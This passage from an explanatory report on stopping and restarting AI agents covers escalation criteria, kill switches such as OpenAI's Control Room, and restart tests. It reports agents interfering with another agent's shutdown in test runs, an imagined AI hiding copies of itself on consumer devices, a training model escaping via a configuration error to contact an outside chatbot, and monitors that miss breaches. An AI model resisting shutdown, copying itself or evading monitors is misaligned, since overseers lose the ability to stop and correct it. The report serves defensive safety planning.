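Several small events can also count together as a signal. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Under one of them, incidents that share a root cause and happen within a set period are assessed together as one. Three kinds of event qualify immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, the escape or theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control.

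Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, and grouping made a clear difference in one. Users of the chatbot Grok had created about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image would have scored as moderate harm, but the images together scored as severe. An AI company could group flags in the same way, so that 30 agents probing one server counted as a serious event. However, Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on a small sample, and it is meant for deciding whom to alert, not what to shut down.

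Grouping doesn't work for harm that never stops, such as distress among a small share of a chatbot's millions of users. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal change in its rate or severity, as banks do with fraud losses. This would suit a public service, but the company would first need a reliable record of the harm's usual rate and severity.

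### Pausing during the diagnosis

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the suspect activity may continue while staff investigate. Pausing the activity first would often be better, because interrupting a computing job is usually much less disruptive than interrupting a pipeline or a reactor.

Suppose half of all breaches involve other runs in the same workload. After a confirmed flag, there is then a 22 percent chance that other runs in that workload are involved in a breach. Suppose also that a break-in does $10 million of harm at a steady rate over 13 hours, about as long as the worst of the attack on Hugging Face lasted. Letting the workload run for another 30 minutes then has an expected cost of about $83,000. If a three-day suspension costs $200,000, a 30-minute pause costs about $1,400 at the same rate.

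The time limit then determines when staff treat the pause as a full suspension with a restart condition, rather than how long a possible breach can continue. Staff are also under less pressure to find a harmless explanation at minute 29, because the agents are already stopped.

The default should also cover a failure of the shutdown equipment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that if a circuit breaker for AI is compromised, the system should disconnect. OpenAI's central Control Room system, announced in November 2026, works this way. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a person or a monitor has ended the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused.

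The person on duty must also be allowed to shut the system down without further approval. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins hijacking other users' requests between one and two in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most users, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded there has been a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them.

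Such written authority seems to be rare. The legal scholar Oren Perez analyzed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80 percent had no usable way to stop the system, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those, the missing element was legal rather than technical. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), which contains the analysis, also examines a company safety framework that has no provision for a model already running. A company can fix part of this problem by reserving the right in its contracts to restrict or withdraw a model in an emergency.

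### Where agents differ from pipes and reactors

Software can do a great deal of damage before people can meet to discuss it, which is a good reason to automate the smallest stop. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Even an automatic stop may come too late to prevent a single harmful action, because some monitors review actions only after an agent has taken them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor for outside developers that works this way. It can stop some conversations automatically, but for others it only sends an alert, and it doesn't cover one type of request.

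Unlike a pipe, an AI agent may also try to prevent a shutdown. Financial Express reports a September 2026 study of 17 models in which an agent interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of test runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. The tests were artificial, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on agents to carry out a shutdown order. Control Room avoids relying on them by cutting off the model's output from outside the job.

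However, cutting off the output doesn't always end what the agent started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's other software can keep running after Control Room has ended the job's access to the model. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may also have delegated work, scheduled a later action or launched a separate program, and that stopping the agent could set off further activity. If an agent has sent a payment instruction, the payment may still go through.

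A safe state for an agent therefore requires more than stopping the model's output. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queued work and saving a copy of the sandbox. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also says that emergency controls may have to cut network access and the links between agents and their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. Revoking credentials matters because later agents can use any that remain, as happened in July with keys that OpenAI's agents left behind.

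An AI that has copied itself is harder to shut down. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices and reassembles them when it sees people relaxing their controls, though nobody has reported such a case. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, which automatic circuit breakers can handle, from deliberate resistance by an AI, which calls for escalating measures that stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. In the first minutes, staff may not know which they are facing. They could stop the agents as they would for an accident, but restart them only after the verification required for deliberate resistance.

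The most extreme measures in that framework, such as shutting down power grids, go far beyond what one company would need. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for these measures because a false alarm would itself be catastrophic.

Stopping a public model can also hurt people uninvolved in the breach. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing a model could cause deaths in some industries. They recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, simpler software or human operators, and keeping a list of essential users who keep access when others lose it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that triggering a shutdown mechanism too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm. A fallback reduces the harm of a shutdown, so less evidence is needed to justify one, just as a backup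 boiler at the hospital would make it easier to justify shutting down the pipeline.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework. They suggest that cloud companies could still shut down large copies running on their computers, but small copies could not be shut down this way. For these models, the last effective trigger comes before publication, when the developer can still require staff to rule out a danger.

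### Objections to a sensitive trigger

A trigger that raises 100 flags a day could exhaust the people who have to respond. They would have less to do if software ended the flagged runs and they saw only the flags that the second monitor confirmed, which in the example is fewer than two a day. But the second monitor would also clear about 70 real breaches a year. Staff could read ten of the cleared flags at random each day, which would find about seven of the 70 and show whether the second monitor was missing more than expected. Monitoring also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

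Outsiders might provoke a shutdown. A competitor or a hostile state could open accounts and give agents instructions designed to set off the monitors, or send agents a forged order to stop. The forgery is easier to prevent. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes test software that lets an agent check the digital signature on a shutdown request to tell whether it came from the operator or an intruder. The company can respond to provoked alarms by restricting the suspicious accounts first and counting all the flags from one customer as a single piece of evidence. An attacker with many accounts could still do damage, which is another reason to require staff to verify a breach before they stop a public service.

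Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and contracts that guarantee availability can push it to restart too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend emergency exceptions in those contracts. They also suggest that companies insure one another against the cost of a required withdrawal, as shipowners do against some large losses.

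Stopping internal work may cost a company less than it seems. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber abilities, so it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week, the computing hardware assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent, while hardware assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. At least some of the hardware seems to have gone to other work. A company that assumes all of it would sit idle will overestimate the cost of a needless shutdown and set its threshold for shutting down too high.

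A shutdown can also destroy evidence. An agent's working memory may disappear when its run ends, and OpenAI's repair in July wiped the message board that would have shown how the agents cooperated. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving logs, model versions and full records of the model's inputs and outputs, before anyone settles on an explanation. This is sensible, but it shouldn't delay the shutdown. Staff can cut the network connection and freeze the run, then copy everything before deleting it. Where another company supplies the sandbox, as Irregular did for Anthropic, the two companies should agree beforehand who does this.

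Investigators sometimes let an intruder continue so they can learn more. This can be worthwhile with a human intruder, but hundreds of AI agents that share what they find could do far more damage in the meantime.

The last objection is that a shutdown may take away a tool that defenders need. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its analysis. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) records that the company used GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events with the help of AI agents. The safeguards refused individual requests, but a full shutdown would have affected the investigators in the same way. A developer could keep access open for approved incident responders, although attackers might try to take over their accounts. Responders would be safer with a second model on their own computers. A model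 with published weights is a dependable backup because nobody can withdraw the weights, although that is a disadvantage when the model is dangerous.

### What to require before a restart

The end of the visible problem is a poor reason to restart. Gruetzemacher argues that if people relax their controls before they have removed the threat, they return to where they started. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through experience, warns that a record of what staff contained doesn't show that they repaired everything derived from the faulty component, that the deletions worked, or that the failure won't return once the agent resumes learning. OpenAI seems to have made this mistake when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

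A few successful test runs are also weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose one run in 100,000 leads to a breach. The company would need about 300,000 clean runs, or three days of normal operation, to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen. It can learn much faster by replaying the situations in which the agents misbehaved. If an agent misbehaved in half of all replays before the repair, there would be less than a 2 percent chance of six clean replays in a row without any improvement. The agents could have learned to behave well only in those situations, so the tests should also include new ones.

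OpenAI has published some restart conditions of this practical kind. In August, it said that many of its Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot, and a monitor detected this. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A disconnection is easier to check than a change in a model's behaviour. But before July, OpenAI had also intended many of its agents to have no internet access, so somebody has to test that the disconnection works.

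Who should approve a restart depends on the size of the stop. Xiyue argues that a developer shouldn't be the final judge of its own incident, and that outside experts should diagnose it while public officials decide what risks to accept. That would be far too slow for a 30-minute pause in one workload, where an engineer from another team would be enough. Independent review is easier to justify when the company has withdrawn a model or stopped a public service. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" before a developer restores a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with auditors and outside testers involved. They add that in some cases the developer should never restore it.

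### Timing the stop in drills

A company can't know that its shutdown trigger works until it has used it. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the company orders agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. The company must test agents in teams, because agents that stop when alone may behave differently together. In September 2026, California's governor asked for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms and on independent, ongoing checks that they work.

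Such a drill tests the last step, but most of the delay at OpenAI and Marshall came earlier, while people decided what the evidence meant. A fuller exercise would plant a simulated breach without warning the staff on duty. The company would then record when the monitor raised a flag, when a person saw it, when somebody decided to stop the model, when its output ended, and when the last key and background program stopped working. Some of these exercises should happen at night or during a shift change.

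OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room covers only the time after the system receives an order to stop. That is about 1 percent of the hour that OpenAI's targets allow for notifying staff and diagnosing an alert. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but a drill that timed the whole hour would probably show that more time could be saved in notification and diagnosis.
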